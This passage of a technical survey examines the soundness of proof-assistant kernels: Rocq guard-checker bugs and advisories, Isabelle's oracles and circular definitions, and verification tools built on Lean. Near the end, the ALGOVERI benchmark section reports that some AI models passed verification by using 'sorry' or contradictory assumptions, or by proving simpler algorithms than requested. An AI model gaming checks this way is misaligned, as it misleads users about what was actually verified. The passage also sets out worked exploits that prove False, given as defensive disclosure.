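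Christine Paulin-Mohring wrote the first guard checker in 1994. Other developers relaxed its rules in 2012 and 2024 and tightened them in 2014 and 2022. The code is now about 1,000 lines long and has no exact specification, so it cannot yet be proved correct.

### Universes, modules and evaluators

Rocq users usually write `Type` without a universe level. The kernel collects constraints on the levels, such as u < v, and checks that some choice of numbers satisfies them all. If it lost the constraint u < v, it might also accept v < u, and a type could then contain itself.

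The module system lets users package definitions behind an interface. A functor is a module that takes another module as an argument. The kernel must check that each module matches its interface, including the universe constraints.

Rocq's kernel, like Lean's, has to evaluate expressions to decide whether they are equal. Besides an ordinary evaluator, it has one that compiles expressions to bytecode and one that translates them to OCaml and then to machine code. These two faster evaluators are part of the kernel, so using them adds no axiom, whereas using Lean's `native_decide` does.

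*MetaRocq* (Tabareau, Winterhalter and colleagues, 2025) puts the kernel at 18,000 lines, including all these parts. *Coq Coq Codet!* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, 2019) gave the same figure, out of about 200,000 lines of OCaml in the whole system. Neither paper explains whether the count includes comments, blank lines or the bytecode interpreter, which is in C. The number did not change in six years, so it is probably a rounded estimate. Besides the kernel, users must also trust OCaml's compiler and runtime.

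### How separate is the separate checker?

Rocq comes with a second program, `coqchk`, that rechecks compiled files. It is much less independent of Rocq's kernel than nanoda is of Lean's. OCaml's *package rocq-runtime* lists only ten modules specific to the checker in version 9.2.0. They handle such things as reading and validating files, inductive definitions and modules. None is a general type checker or a guard checker. `coqchk` uses the kernel's code for both, so an error in the guard checker is likely to affect both Rocq and `coqchk`.

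`coqchk` leaves out the two fast evaluators, which protects it from their bugs. It can also expose errors in how Rocq saves its work. Enrico Tassi ran it on a large mathematical library and found that Rocq had not been storing some universe constraints for modules. A user could have run into that bug by accident.

### The public list of critical bugs

Rocq's developers keep a list of critical bugs found since version 8.0. Debian's copy of the list for version 8.20.0, *critical-bugs.md*, has 49 fixed bugs and six unfixed ones. The table groups the fixed bugs by component and gives an example from each group.

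| Component | Fixed bugs | Example | How long it survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 19 | Confusion between constructors in types with more than 256 | Version 8.1 to 2015 |
| Universes | 7 | Missing constraints on type parameters | May 2006 to August 2019 |
| Typing rules and guard checker | 6 | Wrongly numbered variables in the guard checker | Probably 1994 to December 2008 |
| Conflicts with library axioms | 6 | A false axiom about comparing floating-point numbers | Versions 8.11.0 to 8.11.2 |
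| Modules | 5 | A lost restriction on inductive types | Probably version 7.4 to 8.15.0 |
| Built-in projections | 3 | A missing guard check on extra arguments | May 2014 to July 2016 |
| Other | 3 | Unsafe settings missing from the report of assumptions | Versions 8.11 to 8.13 |

The bugs for which the list dates both the mistake and the fix lasted from 18 months to more than 13 years. Some others affected only a single release.

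One of the evaluator bugs came from translating names. The native evaluator turned the Greek letter α into `__U03b1_`, which is also a legal name in Rocq. A user could define one name as `True` and the other as `False`, and the evaluator would treat them as identical.

According to the list, `coqchk` is unaffected by 23 of the 49 fixed bugs, mostly because it lacks the fast evaluators. `coqchk` also rejects the files produced by two of the unfixed bugs, which concern `Print Assumptions`, Rocq's counterpart to Lean's `#print axioms`. *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking*, an advisory from the security firm VulnCheck, explains one of these two bugs. A module can switch off universe checking, prove `False`, and pass the result through a functor. The functor copies the proof but loses the record that the check was off, so `Print Assumptions` reports nothing unusual.

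In *Coq Coq Correct!*, Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues (2020) estimated that people find one critical bug in Rocq's kernel each year. The list suggests more than two a year, although it also includes errors in library axioms and in `coqchk`. Sozeau and colleagues thought an accidental proof of `False` very unlikely, but warned that a malicious developer could use these bugs to produce fake proofs that are hard to detect.

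More problems with the guard checker have come up since version 8.20. According to Rocq Prover's list of recent changes, in September 2025 version 9.1 fixed three errors in the checker, each of which made Rocq inconsistent.

### The search of March 2026

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to look for proofs of `False` in Rocq and in three Lean checkers. With hints from experts and about 72 hours of computing, the model found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in Lean4Lean and none in Lean's official kernel. Most of the Rocq bugs were in the guard checker and the module system.

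VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint*, which credits Stérin and Jonathan Brossard, describes one of the guard-checker bugs. It involves a function that contains two others, which call each other. A simplified example shows the mistake:

```
f(0)    = 0          f(m + 1)    = 1 + g(m, 1)
g(x, 0) = f(x)       g(x, k + 1) = h(x + 1, k)
h(x, 0) = f(x)       h(x, k + 1) = g(x + 1, k)
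```

Here `f` contains `g` and `h`. When `f` receives m + 1, it passes m to `g` as x, so x starts out smaller than the original argument. If `g` and `h` always passed x on unchanged, calling `f(x)` would be safe. But the guard checker looked for changes to x only where a function called itself. Since `g` and `h` call only each other, it treated x as fixed, although every call between them adds 1. This gives

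f(1) = 1 + g(0, 1) = 1 + h(1, 0) = 1 + f(1)

No natural number equals its own successor, so `False` follows. The proof needs no axioms, plugins or unsafe settings, and `Print Assumptions` shows nothing wrong. The bug first appeared in version 8.20, released in 2024. That year, Hugo Herbelin relaxed the guard rules for arguments that nested functions pass on unchanged, which probably introduced the bug.

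A second bug, described in VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint*, affected every version before 9.2.0. A recursive function could pass itself to another recursive function, which then applied it to a value that was not smaller. The guard checker did not follow the call through the second function, although it would have found the bad call by unfolding the definition of a non-recursive one.

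Both fixes came in version 9.2.0, which Rocq Prover (2026) dates to March 27. Two other errors were still in that version. OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) describes a guard-checker bug that appears when a proof rewrites a type into another it has shown to be equal. The published proof of `False` uses two extra axioms, but these are consistent with Rocq's logic, so the fault is in the guard checker. The fix was still awaiting approval when the record appeared in August.

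The other error involves both modules and universes. A user can switch off universe checking inside a module and expect it to come back on when the module ends. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026) reports that Rocq restored the main setting but not a second copy of it, which the universe checker used. Vasilev's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) reports that Fedora, a Linux distribution, fixed this in October with its packages for Rocq 9.3.0.

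Stérin cautioned that the hints for Rocq were more precise than those for Lean. A precise hint can direct a model to a weak part of the code. The seven-to-zero result therefore does not show that Lean's official kernel has fewer soundness bugs than Rocq's, or that its bugs are harder to find. A fair test would need equally precise hints and the same amount of computing for each system.

The zero result for Lean also does not show that its kernel was sound, since the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture exploited a bug in it four months later. The result may still be partly due to Lean's design, because its kernel has neither a guard checker nor functors. The search does show that a general-purpose model with some expert help could find several ways to prove `False` in a mature proof assistant within days.

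### What MetaRocq has verified

The MetaRocq project defines Rocq's logic inside Rocq and proves a type checker correct against that definition. In *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq*, Sozeau, Forster and colleagues (2024) proved that the checker accepts every term that the rules allow and no others. Trying to prove that it accepts every valid term exposed valid terms that Rocq's official type checker wrongly rejected. The developers fixed that in version 8.14.

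The central function tests whether two well-typed expressions are equal and returns a proof either way, so a wrong answer would be a type error. A user of the verified checker needs to trust the roughly 1,000 lines of rules it follows, rather than the checker's code. The proofs are far longer. Tabareau and colleagues put MetaRocq at 250,000 lines in total, including 150,000 about the logic and 20,000 for the type checker.

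The verified checker covers only part of what Rocq's kernel does:

| Part of the kernel | Status in MetaRocq |
|---|---|
| Basic typing rules | Verified |
| Universe constraints | Verified, except for template polymorphism |
| Equality by ordinary evaluation | Verified, except for η-conversion |
| Guard checker | Assumed |
| Module system | Omitted |
| Fast evaluators | Omitted |

Template polymorphism lets a single definition, such as that of lists, work at several universe levels. It caused the missing-constraint bug that was in Rocq from 2006 to 2019. With η-conversion, Rocq treats a function f as equal to the function that takes x and returns f(x).

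MetaRocq's proofs assume a guard checker with certain properties. For example, it must still accept a function after its variables are renamed or part of its body is evaluated. The proofs also assume that evaluating any well-typed term eventually stops. A guard checker that accepted the example with `f`, `g` and `h` would make that assumption false, and the correctness theorem would no longer apply. MetaRocq does not protect against most of the seven bugs because they were in parts it assumes or omits.

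Tan and Forster have begun to close the largest gap by rewriting the existing guard checker in Rocq. Next, they need to work out from the code which functions the checker should accept, and state this as a precise rule, before anyone can prove that a guard checker follows it.

### Why Rocq cannot prove its own consistency

The assumption that evaluation always stops implies that Rocq is consistent. Evaluating a proof of `False` would eventually produce a fully simplified result, still of type `False`. That result would have to begin with a constructor of `False`, but `False` has none, so no proof of `False` can exist.

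Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. *What Does It Take to Certify a Conversion Checker?* (2025) notes that such a system also cannot prove any property that implies its consistency. One such property is that evaluation always stops for Rocq's entire logic, so Rocq cannot prove this if it is consistent. Such a proof would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent Rocq could prove every statement.

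The theorem does not prevent Rocq from checking that a program follows Rocq's rules, as MetaRocq does. Researchers could also prove a relative result. Tan and Forster hope to show that Rocq's evaluation always stops if evaluation always stops in a logic with a simpler guard condition, so people would have to trust only the simpler logic. A full proof inside Rocq may even be possible for a version of Rocq with a limited number of universes.

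Rocq's existing kernel checks MetaRocq's proofs, so an error in that kernel could make it accept a false lemma. One of these proofs relied on a bug in the guard checker. MetaRocq's 2025 release notes, *v1.4-9.0.1*, list a repair to that proof, made after Rocq's developers fixed the guard checker.

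## Isabelle and the protected theorem type

Isabelle's kernel is a collection of ML functions that create theorems, and a proof is a program that calls these functions. As in Milner's LCF, only these functions can create values of the theorem type, `thm`. When the program finishes, Isabelle keeps the theorem and a brief record of its origins. It normally doesn't build a complete proof term like the ones that the Lean and Rocq kernels check.

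### A theorem from five function calls

Take the claim that if A holds, and A implies B, then B holds. If A is x < 0 and B is −x ≥ 0, this is the step in the absolute-value proof that applies a library lemma. Five kernel calls are enough to prove it:

```
val a  = Thm.assume A            (* A ⊢ A *)
val ab = Thm.assume AB           (* A ⟹ B ⊢ A ⟹ B *)
val b  = Thm.implies_elim ab a   (* A, A ⟹ B ⊢ B *)
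val t  = Thm.implies_intr AB b   (* A ⊢ (A ⟹ B) ⟹ B *)
val u  = Thm.implies_intr A t    (* ⊢ A ⟹ (A ⟹ B) ⟹ B *)
```

`AB` stands for the statement A ⟹ B, where the arrow means "implies". The comments show the theorem that each call returns, with its hypotheses to the left of ⊢. `assume` accepts any statement, even False, but records it as a hypothesis, so assuming False proves only that False holds if False holds. `implies_intr` moves a hypothesis into the theorem's conclusion, as the premise of an implication.

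`implies_elim` must check that the left side of the implication matches the second theorem. Without this check, a user could combine "False ⟹ P" with the theorem "True" to prove any proposition P.

Proof methods make these calls for the user. ML's type checker would reject a method containing code that constructed a `thm` directly.

This puts Poly/ML, the ML compiler and runtime, in the trusted computing base. Makarius Wenzel, who manages Isabelle's releases, considers the protected type and a safe ML environment equally important. He writes that even a fully verified `thm` module would be unreliable if users could "poke around arbitrarily" in the ML system around it. The danger is practical because a theory file, the ordinary source file of an Isabelle proof, can contain ML code that runs in the same process as the kernel.

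The boundary of the kernel is also hard to draw. The module that defines `thm` relies on other code to substitute terms, compare types and keep track of definitions, so a line count depends on how much of that code it includes. Some of that code is easy to get wrong. In a discussion with Schmalz and Paulson, Mark Adams wrote that most HOL systems, perhaps all, had at some point contained errors in operations such as substitution. For example, "for every y there is an x different from y" is true of the integers, but replacing y with x without renaming the original x gives "there is an x different from x", which is false.

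### Oracles, compiled code and the build tool

An oracle is ML code that Isabelle allows to create theorems without using the inference rules. The kernel marks every theorem that depends on an oracle, including those that depend on the placeholder `sorry`, which uses one. Kubota, a participant on Isabelle's mailing list, posted a short program that searches a theorem's record for the mark.

The proof method `eval` also uses an oracle. Like Lean's `native_decide`, it relies on the result of compiled code. It therefore depends on Isabelle's code generator, which translates definitions into languages such as Standard ML, and on the compiler for that language.

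An error in this chain appeared in December 2025. Matichuk (2025), in *Incorrect result from signed right-shift when using Code_Target_Numeral*, reported that an Isabelle release candidate shifted the signed 32-bit number 0x80000010 (−2,147,483,632) right by five places and returned −67,108,863. This shift should divide by 32 and round down, so the correct result is −67,108,864.

The result was wrong only if the user imported a particular library. According to Isabelle's *NEWS* (2025), that library had begun to use the target language's shift operation, and Poly/ML's version had a bug. With `eval`, a user could have turned the wrong number into a false theorem, although the theorem would have been marked as depending on the oracle. *Release Candidates for Isabelle2025-1* (2025) calls the bug a serious problem and lists a fix nine days before the final release.

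That release had a different error in `isabelle build`, the command that reports success. It is supposed to reject any project that contains `sorry`, but in Isabelle2025-1 it accepted such projects because a default setting made it treat the commands in a file as if a person were typing them. A team that relied on a successful build could have published an unfinished proof as a finished one. The kernel was not at fault, and Kubota's program looks for the mark that `sorry` leaves. Makarius (2026), in *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1*, announced a replacement in January. The previous release that had to replace another in this way was Isabelle2013-2.

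The editor's display also matters because people read theorems there. Stevens (2026), in *Printing of dummy terms in syntax translations*, found that Isabelle displayed the function `λ(x, _). 1` as `λ(x, uu_). 1`, which it could not read back in. This was only a nuisance, but a display error that produced a different formula that Isabelle could read could mislead a reviewer.

In *Release Candidates for Isabelle2026*, Makarius (2026) lists two more changes to trusted code: minor improvements to "kernel integrity" and a patch for a conflict between Poly/ML's memory management and its generation of machine code. He does not connect either to a false theorem.

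### Definitions that went in a circle

Isabelle/HOL, the logic that most Isabelle users work in, lets one constant have different definitions for different types. For example, zero can be the number 0 for integers and a grid of zeros for matrices. The user declares such a constant first and defines it later, one type at a time. In most other HOL systems, the user introduces a constant and its definition together, and the definition can mention only constants that already exist.

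The delay makes circular definitions possible. Suppose a user declares two properties, c and d, and then defines them as follows:

- For a natural number x, c(x) means "not d(x)".
- For an x of any type, d(x) means c(x).

Neither definition mentions the constant it defines, but together they make c(0) equivalent to "not c(0)", which proves False.

*From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019), a history of the system, recounts Obua's 2006 discovery that Isabelle accepted inconsistent overloaded definitions. Wenzel and Haftmann proposed a simple kernel check that was strict enough to exclude a few existing theories. According to Isabelle's changelog, overloaded definitions were "now actually checked" for cycles, with an `unchecked` option for users who wanted to take the risk.

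The check still missed cycles that passed through a type. Kunčar and Popescu published the problem in 2015. Three steps are enough to produce it:

1. Declare a truth value c, without defining it.
2. Define a type T with one element for each member of the set {True, c}.
3. Define c as "T has two different elements".

If c is true, the set contains only True, so T has one element and c is false. If c is false, the set contains True and False, so T has two elements and c is true. Both cases are contradictory, and no step uses an axiom or an oracle.

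Kunčar and Popescu's repair tracks dependencies through types as well as constants. Here, c depends on T because its definition mentions T, and T depends on c, so the extended check finds the cycle and rejects the last definition. Popescu summarizes their proof in a mailing-list post, saying that delayed overloaded definitions and type definitions that pass the checks are jointly consistent with the rules of HOL.

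That first proof was on paper. Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach (2020), in *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, gave the first machine-checked version and had to fix the original construction in a few places. *Mechanisation of Model-theoretic Conservative Extension for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2021) uses the same dependencies to show which existing symbols a new definition does not affect. These proofs are about the logic, so an error in the ML code that searches for cycles could still allow a bad definition.

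People on the mailing list disagreed about how serious the 2015 discovery was. Kubota argued that it was a flaw in the logic itself, unlike tricks that misuse ML, which a reader can spot in the proof file. He was right that the logic was at fault, because the kernel applied its rule for definitions correctly but the rule was too weak, as it had been in early versions of HOL. The 2006 problem looks more like an error in the code, since the changelog implies that Isabelle had been missing a necessary check. The distinction between logic and code is not quite clean, because Wenzel's original 1997 theory of overloading had excluded the mixture of overloaded constants and type definitions that Isabelle later accepted.

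Paulson has written that he never saw a piece of work spoiled by a soundness bug in a theorem prover, but saw many spoiled by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. The circular definition of c fits his experience, since nobody would write it by accident, but a program that searched for proofs of False could easily find it.

### Rechecking an Isabelle proof

To keep several processor cores busy, Isabelle can issue a theorem before its proof has finished, on the promise that the proof will follow. A 2016 mailing-list discussion among Nipkow, Makarius, Pollack and Paulson concerned a circular proof that exploited this multithreading, in which the promised proof relied on the promised theorem. Isabelle can also record proof terms if the user asks for them, and Nipkow reported that its checker for these terms rejected the circular proof.

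He also warned that proof terms shared much of their code with the rest of the system. Pollack had asked what Isabelle offered in place of Rocq's `coqchk`, but Isabelle had no stand-alone checker. Makarius wanted somebody else to write and maintain one. It would run on a language implementation other than Poly/ML and follow a definition of HOL common to all the HOL systems.

In *Isabelle's Metalogic*, Nipkow and Roßkopf (2021) formalized Isabelle's metalogic, the small logic in which Isabelle defines HOL and other logics, and wrote a checker for its proof terms. They proved in Isabelle/HOL that every theorem whose proof the checker accepts can be derived in the metalogic. Their definitions copy the way Isabelle's ML code represents terms and types, so little unverified code is needed to connect the checker to Isabelle. They ran the checker on all the proofs in a range of theories.

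They describe the checker as inefficient, so it suits an occasional audit better than everyday use. It also leaves much of Makarius's request unmet, because Isabelle checked the correctness proof and the checker runs inside Isabelle. A bug in Poly/ML could affect both the original proof and the recheck. The checker also would not have caught the circular definition of c, because it confirms that a theorem follows from the axioms and definitions of its theory, and False does follow from those.

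Paulson proposed readable proofs as a further safeguard. If a proof states its intermediate steps, a mathematician can follow it without trusting any software. Adams objected that this does little for proofs with highly automated steps, such as the long calculations with inequalities in Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture.

### How Sledgehammer uses a solver without trusting it

Much of Isabelle's automation comes from Sledgehammer, a tool that asks outside programs for help. They include SMT solvers such as Z3 and cvc5, and superposition provers, which search for proofs by combining general statements and equations. When a user calls Sledgehammer on a goal, it does the following:

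1. It selects facts from the library that seem relevant, and translates them and the goal into each program's language.
2. If a program reports a proof, Sledgehammer notes which facts the proof used.
3. It tries to prove the goal again from those few facts, inside Isabelle. According to *QED at Large*, this usually means a call to `metis`, a superposition prover whose steps go through the kernel.
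4. If that works, it suggests a single line for the user's file. Otherwise, it tries to convert the outside proof into a longer Isabelle proof, step by step.

Isabelle also has a method called `smt`, which runs the solver again, obtains a detailed proof and replays its steps through the kernel.

If Z3 wrongly returned "unsatisfiable" for the absolute-value function without its minus sign, Dafny would report the function as verified. In Isabelle, `metis` would fail to find a proof, and `smt` would fail at the step where Z3 went wrong. The user would lose some time, but Isabelle would not create a theorem.

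This approach also makes Isabelle lose some correct answers. *Reconstructing veriT Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (2019) reports that Isabelle could rebuild more than 90% of Z3's proofs in a Sledgehammer benchmark. *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (2025) tested superposition provers and reports that, when an outside program had found a proof, Sledgehammer produced a one-line Isabelle proof in 94% of cases. The other 6% needed a longer proof or failed.

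Most of the one-line proofs in that test, 70% of all cases, included instantiations. These specify which values to put into a general fact, so `metis` doesn't have to search for them. Sledgehammer gained this option in 2025, but it was off by default.

These rates do not predict results for Dafny or Verus queries, because Sledgehammer works on one goal at a time and passes on a short list of facts, whereas a Verus query can contain thousands of lines of prelude. Researchers once used Isabelle to check Z3's proofs for problems from the SMT solvers' annual competition, which are closer to a verifier's queries, but by 2019 the code that read those problem files had been lost.

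Few finished proofs depend on a solver. In the two Isabelle developments that the 2019 paper tested, Sledgehammer found about 11,000 proofs, and only about 2% of them used `smt`. Those few are harder to maintain, because Isabelle has to rerun the solver every time somebody rechecks the file. Blanchette (2024), in *Proven support for Linux ARM64*, pointed out that Isabelle can avoid this by storing the solver's proofs, but that the Archive of Formal Proofs, its main public collection, does not do so. Without a version of Z3 for ARM-based Linux machines, their users would be unable to load many of the archive's entries. The October 2026 release candidate still had no such version.

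Isabelle is also slow to change solvers, probably because the code that replays proofs depends on the exact format each solver uses. The 2026 candidates accept cvc5 in the `smt` method, and *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (2026) cites work by Lachnitt and colleagues on improving how Isabelle rebuilds solver proofs. But the candidates still include Z3 4.4.0, and Makarius wrote in July that Isabelle was stuck with "a very old side-branch of the sources". That version predates the fuzzing campaigns that found hundreds of soundness bugs in Z3. A Dafny user would have good reason to replace it, but in Isabelle a wrong answer from Z3 can become a theorem only if the kernel accepts the replayed proof.

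## Dafny-style verification inside Lean

Dafny's users write loops and invariants and leave most of the proof to the tool, but they must trust a large amount of software. Three tools try to offer similar convenience while leaving the final check to Lean's kernel. Velvet is a Dafny-like verifier written as a Lean library, mvcgen is Lean's own verification condition generator, and Aeneas translates Rust programs into Lean.

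### A VC generator with a soundness proof

In Velvet, the absolute-value function could read:

```
method Abs (x : Int) return (r : Int)
  ensures r ≥ 0 ∧ (r = x ∨ r = -x) do
  if x < 0 then return -x else return x

prove_correct Abs by loom_solve <;> loom_smt [*]
```

The verification conditions are the same two implications as in Dafny, but for Velvet a Lean theorem guarantees that a program meets its specification if its conditions hold.

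That theorem comes from Loom, a framework for building verifiers that Gladshtein, Pîrlea and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational Multi-Modal Program Verifiers*, illustrate with a toy banking language. Their method has four steps:

1. The program becomes an ordinary Lean function. A command that withdraws an amount a, for example, becomes a function that takes the balance b and returns b − a.
2. Loom defines the weakest precondition (wp) from what that function returns. For any condition Q on the new balance, wp(withdraw a)(Q)(b) = Q(b − a).
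3. General theorems, proved in Lean, extend this to whole programs. One states that the wp of two commands in sequence comes from the wp of each. Another states that if Q implies R, then wp(m)(Q) implies wp(m)(R) for any program m.
4. A tactic uses these theorems to reduce the specification to VCs. If the new balance plus a must equal the old balance, the condition is (b − a) + a = b.

Boogie's rule for assignments is C# code that users must trust, whereas Loom's rule follows from the definition of the program. If a Loom developer wrote a loop rule that overlooked a changed variable, the soundness proof would fail. F* draws on related theory, but Gladshtein and colleagues note that its VC generator is still a trusted part of the compiler. Velvet also avoids two limits of the verified generators for Dafny and B3, because it connects to a solver and a kernel has checked its soundness proof.

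Users must still trust the kernel and the code that expands Velvet's syntax. If that code dropped an `ensures` clause, Lean would prove a weaker theorem than users intended. But users can inspect the theorem, because it is an ordinary Lean statement. To run the program, users must also trust Lean's compiler and runtime.

Velvet's settings affect what a successful proof means. By default, a program that runs forever satisfies any postcondition, even False. *Velvet* (Gladshtein, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a square-root program whose loop adds 1 to i on each pass. Without that line, the loop never ends, but the proof still succeeds. With a one-line option, the proof must also show that the program terminates. Another option determines whether a program with arbitrary choices must be correct for every choice or for only one.

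### When Velvet still trusts a solver

The command `loom_solve` first tries Lean's `grind` tactic, which uses techniques from SMT solvers but produces a proof term for the kernel to check. If `grind` can't prove a condition, a person or an AI system can write the proof, and the kernel checks that too.

The command `loom_smt` instead uses a library called lean-auto to translate a condition into solver input, then sends it to cvc5 or, if the user prefers, Z3. Gladshtein and colleagues state that Velvet currently trusts the solver's answer. An error in the solver or in lean-auto could therefore make Velvet accept a false condition. Since the kernel requires a proof term, Velvet has to fill in the missing proof with an axiom or placeholder, which `#print axioms` should reveal.

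Another library, Lean-SMT, can rebuild a solver's proof in Lean. A user who adds this step no longer has to trust the solver, but cannot use a correct answer if the library fails to rebuild its proof.

Feng, Kurin and colleagues write in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) that Velvet "needs not be trusted" because Lean has checked its VC generation. This is true of the VC generator, but the claim is too strong for any program whose proof relies on `loom_smt`.

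Gladshtein and colleagues compared Velvet with Dafny on 27 programs, averaging 23 lines each in Lean. `grind` was enough to verify 26 of them, in some cases with extra lemmas, so those results do not depend on an SMT solver. The exception, a test for prime numbers, used cvc5 for nonlinear arithmetic, an area where fuzzing had exposed many solver bugs.

Both tools verified 21 programs automatically and needed manual help with the same six. On those six, Velvet's proofs were on average 4.9 times shorter, mainly because Lean's libraries already contained the necessary lemmas. In one case, the Dafny user had to define a function that counts an element's occurrences in a list and prove how it behaves when two lists are joined, while Lean's standard library already had both the function and the lemma.

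Velvet took 3.67 times as long as Dafny on average. Most programs took Velvet less than three seconds, and much of that was fixed overhead. The slowest took 28.6 seconds, compared with about one second in Dafny.

Velvet's developers chose the programs for the comparison themselves. Velvet cannot yet handle a global heap, so the comparison leaves out programs that depend on shared mutable references, such as doubly linked lists. These are the programs for which Dafny needs its complicated heap encoding.

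### mvcgen and a proof with a hole

Lean's `mvcgen` is a tactic that turns a claim about a program into verification conditions (VCs), using a lemma about each operation the program performs. A newer tactic, `vcgen`, supports contracts written beside the code. Lean's release notes for version 4.34.0 describe this syntax as experimental and give an example function that doubles the numbers in a list and adds them up. The postcondition is that the result equals twice some number k, and the loop invariant is that the running total is even. Automation proves the invariant but does not find k, so the programmer adds a final line giving k as half the total. According to Lean FRO's *Lean.Elab.Tactic.Do.Contract*, Lean expands a function written with a contract into a plain function and a separate theorem about it, which `vcgen` proves.

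Because `vcgen` must produce a proof term, users do not have to trust its code. For example, a bug fixed in version 4.34.0 meant that `vcgen` could report success while leaving a hole in the proof when a program contained a branch that could never run. The kernel rejected the incomplete proof, so the user got an error message.

### Why users must trust Aeneas

Aeneas translates safe Rust into purely functional Lean code. The `transfer_funds` function from the Verus example would become a Lean function that takes two accounts and an amount, and returns two updated accounts. Users then prove theorems about the Lean function. This translation depends on Rust's rule that two mutable references cannot point to the same account.

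The translator stays in the trusted computing base because Lean's kernel checks proofs about the translated program, not the Rust original. If Aeneas translated `<=` as `<`, Lean could correctly prove a theorem about the altered function while the Rust compiler built the original. Velvet avoids this problem because the program that runs and the program in the theorem come from the same Lean definition.

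To remove Aeneas from the trusted computing base, researchers would have to define Rust's semantics in Lean and prove that the translation preserves them. They could prove this once for the translator, or have Aeneas produce a certificate for each program, as researchers did for part of Boogie.

Aeneas is attractive because engineers can keep writing ordinary Rust. Microsoft uses it to verify a Rust version of its cryptographic library SymCrypt. Lean FRO's *A Brief History of Lean* dates a Microsoft Research report on that work to July 2026. A team at Google is also using Aeneas for code with `unsafe` operations. Their tool, Anneal, lets developers describe such an operation with an axiom, which adds an unchecked assumption to the proof.

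SampCert is a library that Amazon uses to protect personal data in statistics. Its developers proved the algorithms correct in Lean and wrote their own program to extract code from them. They have to trust that extractor, but not Lean's compiler.

### Making VC generation fast enough

In a June 2026 presentation, the Lean FRO said that VC generation in proof assistants "has not scaled so far". It cited earlier findings about Rocq by Adam Chlipala's group and said that Lean had the same problem.

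Andres Erbsen, an engineer at Google, reduced the problem to a small test. A program reads a number into b, copies it to a, and then doubles a and subtracts b from it n times. Since 2b − b = b, a always ends up equal to the input. This is easy to see, but the time to prove it with MetaM, Lean's usual tactic framework, grows faster than the length of the program. Each assignment can add a layer to the expression that describes the variables, so a tactic that copies or rescans that expression does more work at every step.

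To address this, the developers created SymM, a new framework for tactics. It applies rules more efficiently, stores repeated parts of an expression only once, and reuses work from one VC to the next. With SymM, the time for Erbsen's test grew linearly with the program's length up to n = 1,000. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.31.0* (2026) reports that a version of mvcgen rebuilt on SymM was more than 100 times faster on some synthetic tests.

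Velvet ran faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks after an intern moved it to SymM, and was competitive on the other three. The developers called these results preliminary. They show that small programs can be verified quickly even when a kernel checks every step, but not whether large systems can. The Lean FRO also hopes to help verify the messaging protocol Signal and its Rust implementation, and said that without SymM this would be "too slow and painful". Its later roadmap still listed support for Aeneas as future work.

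### The same 77 tasks in Dafny, Verus and Lean

Verification takes more than machine time, because somebody also has to write the invariants and proofs. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) measures how well AI models do this on 77 tasks based on textbook algorithms, including red-black trees, shortest paths and Gaussian elimination. Each task has equivalent specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, whereas earlier benchmarks often gave the tools different or unequally difficult problems.

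A model receives a description and a specification, and must write the program and its proof. It can then use the verifier's error messages to repair them. A language model judges whether each accepted solution implements the requested algorithm. In the table, the first number in each pair is the percentage of tasks for which the verifier accepted a solution, and the second is the percentage for which the judge also accepted it.

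| Model | Attempts × repair rounds | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1 × 8 | 49.4 / 42.9 | 14.3 / 11.7 | 23.4 / 11.7 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 1 × 15 | 55.8 / 40.3 | 26.0 / 24.7 | 9.1 / 7.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1 × 15 | 41.6 / 30.5 | 7.8 / 6.5 | 5.2 / 5.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 × 15 | 44.2 / 28.6 | 13.0 / 10.4 | 26.0 / 14.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 × 15 | 32.5 / 29.9 | 13.0 / 13.0 | 6.5 / 6.5 |
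| Qwen3-Next-80B | 10 × 15 | 35.1 / 33.8 | 11.7 / 10.4 | 5.2 / 5.2 |
| Devstral-2-123B | 10 × 15 | 33.8 / 18.2 | 14.3 / 13.0 | 6.5 / 6.5 |

The last four models had ten attempts at each task, so their scores are not directly comparable with the other models' scores. With a single attempt, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 13.5% in Dafny and 7.0% in both Verus and Lean after the judge's check.

Every model did best in Dafny, but Dafny's solver, Z3, cannot be the whole reason, because Verus uses it too. GPT-5.3 Codex did equally well in Verus and Lean, and GPT-OSS-120B did better in Lean. Zhao and colleagues attribute much of Dafny's advantage to its unlimited integers and automatic memory management. Gemini-3 Flash kept making syntax and type errors in Verus, and in Lean it often cited lemmas that do not exist or failed to apply real ones. Keeping the specifications equivalent sometimes made them unnatural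 for Lean, which may also have put it at a disadvantage.

The judge rejected half of GPT-5.3 Codex's accepted Lean solutions. Across the benchmark, some models used `sorry` or a contradictory `assume`, while others verified a simpler algorithm than the one requested. A check for permitted axioms would catch `sorry`, but a kernel would accept a correct proof about a simpler algorithm.

### What cheaper proofs change

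The benchmark supports a practical argument for solver-based tools. Gemini-3 Flash completed 31 tasks in Dafny and six in Lean. For most of the other 25, the realistic alternative to a Dafny proof was no proof. An honest team is much more likely to make a mistake in an unverified red-black tree than to accidentally rely on a soundness bug in Z3.

These rates describe models from early 2026, and AI has since produced much larger Lean proofs. The Lean FRO timeline records that Anthropic announced a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in September. Software projects have also reported large savings:

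- Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to help verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. The Lean proof has 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Sergey still had to devise the new proof strategies.
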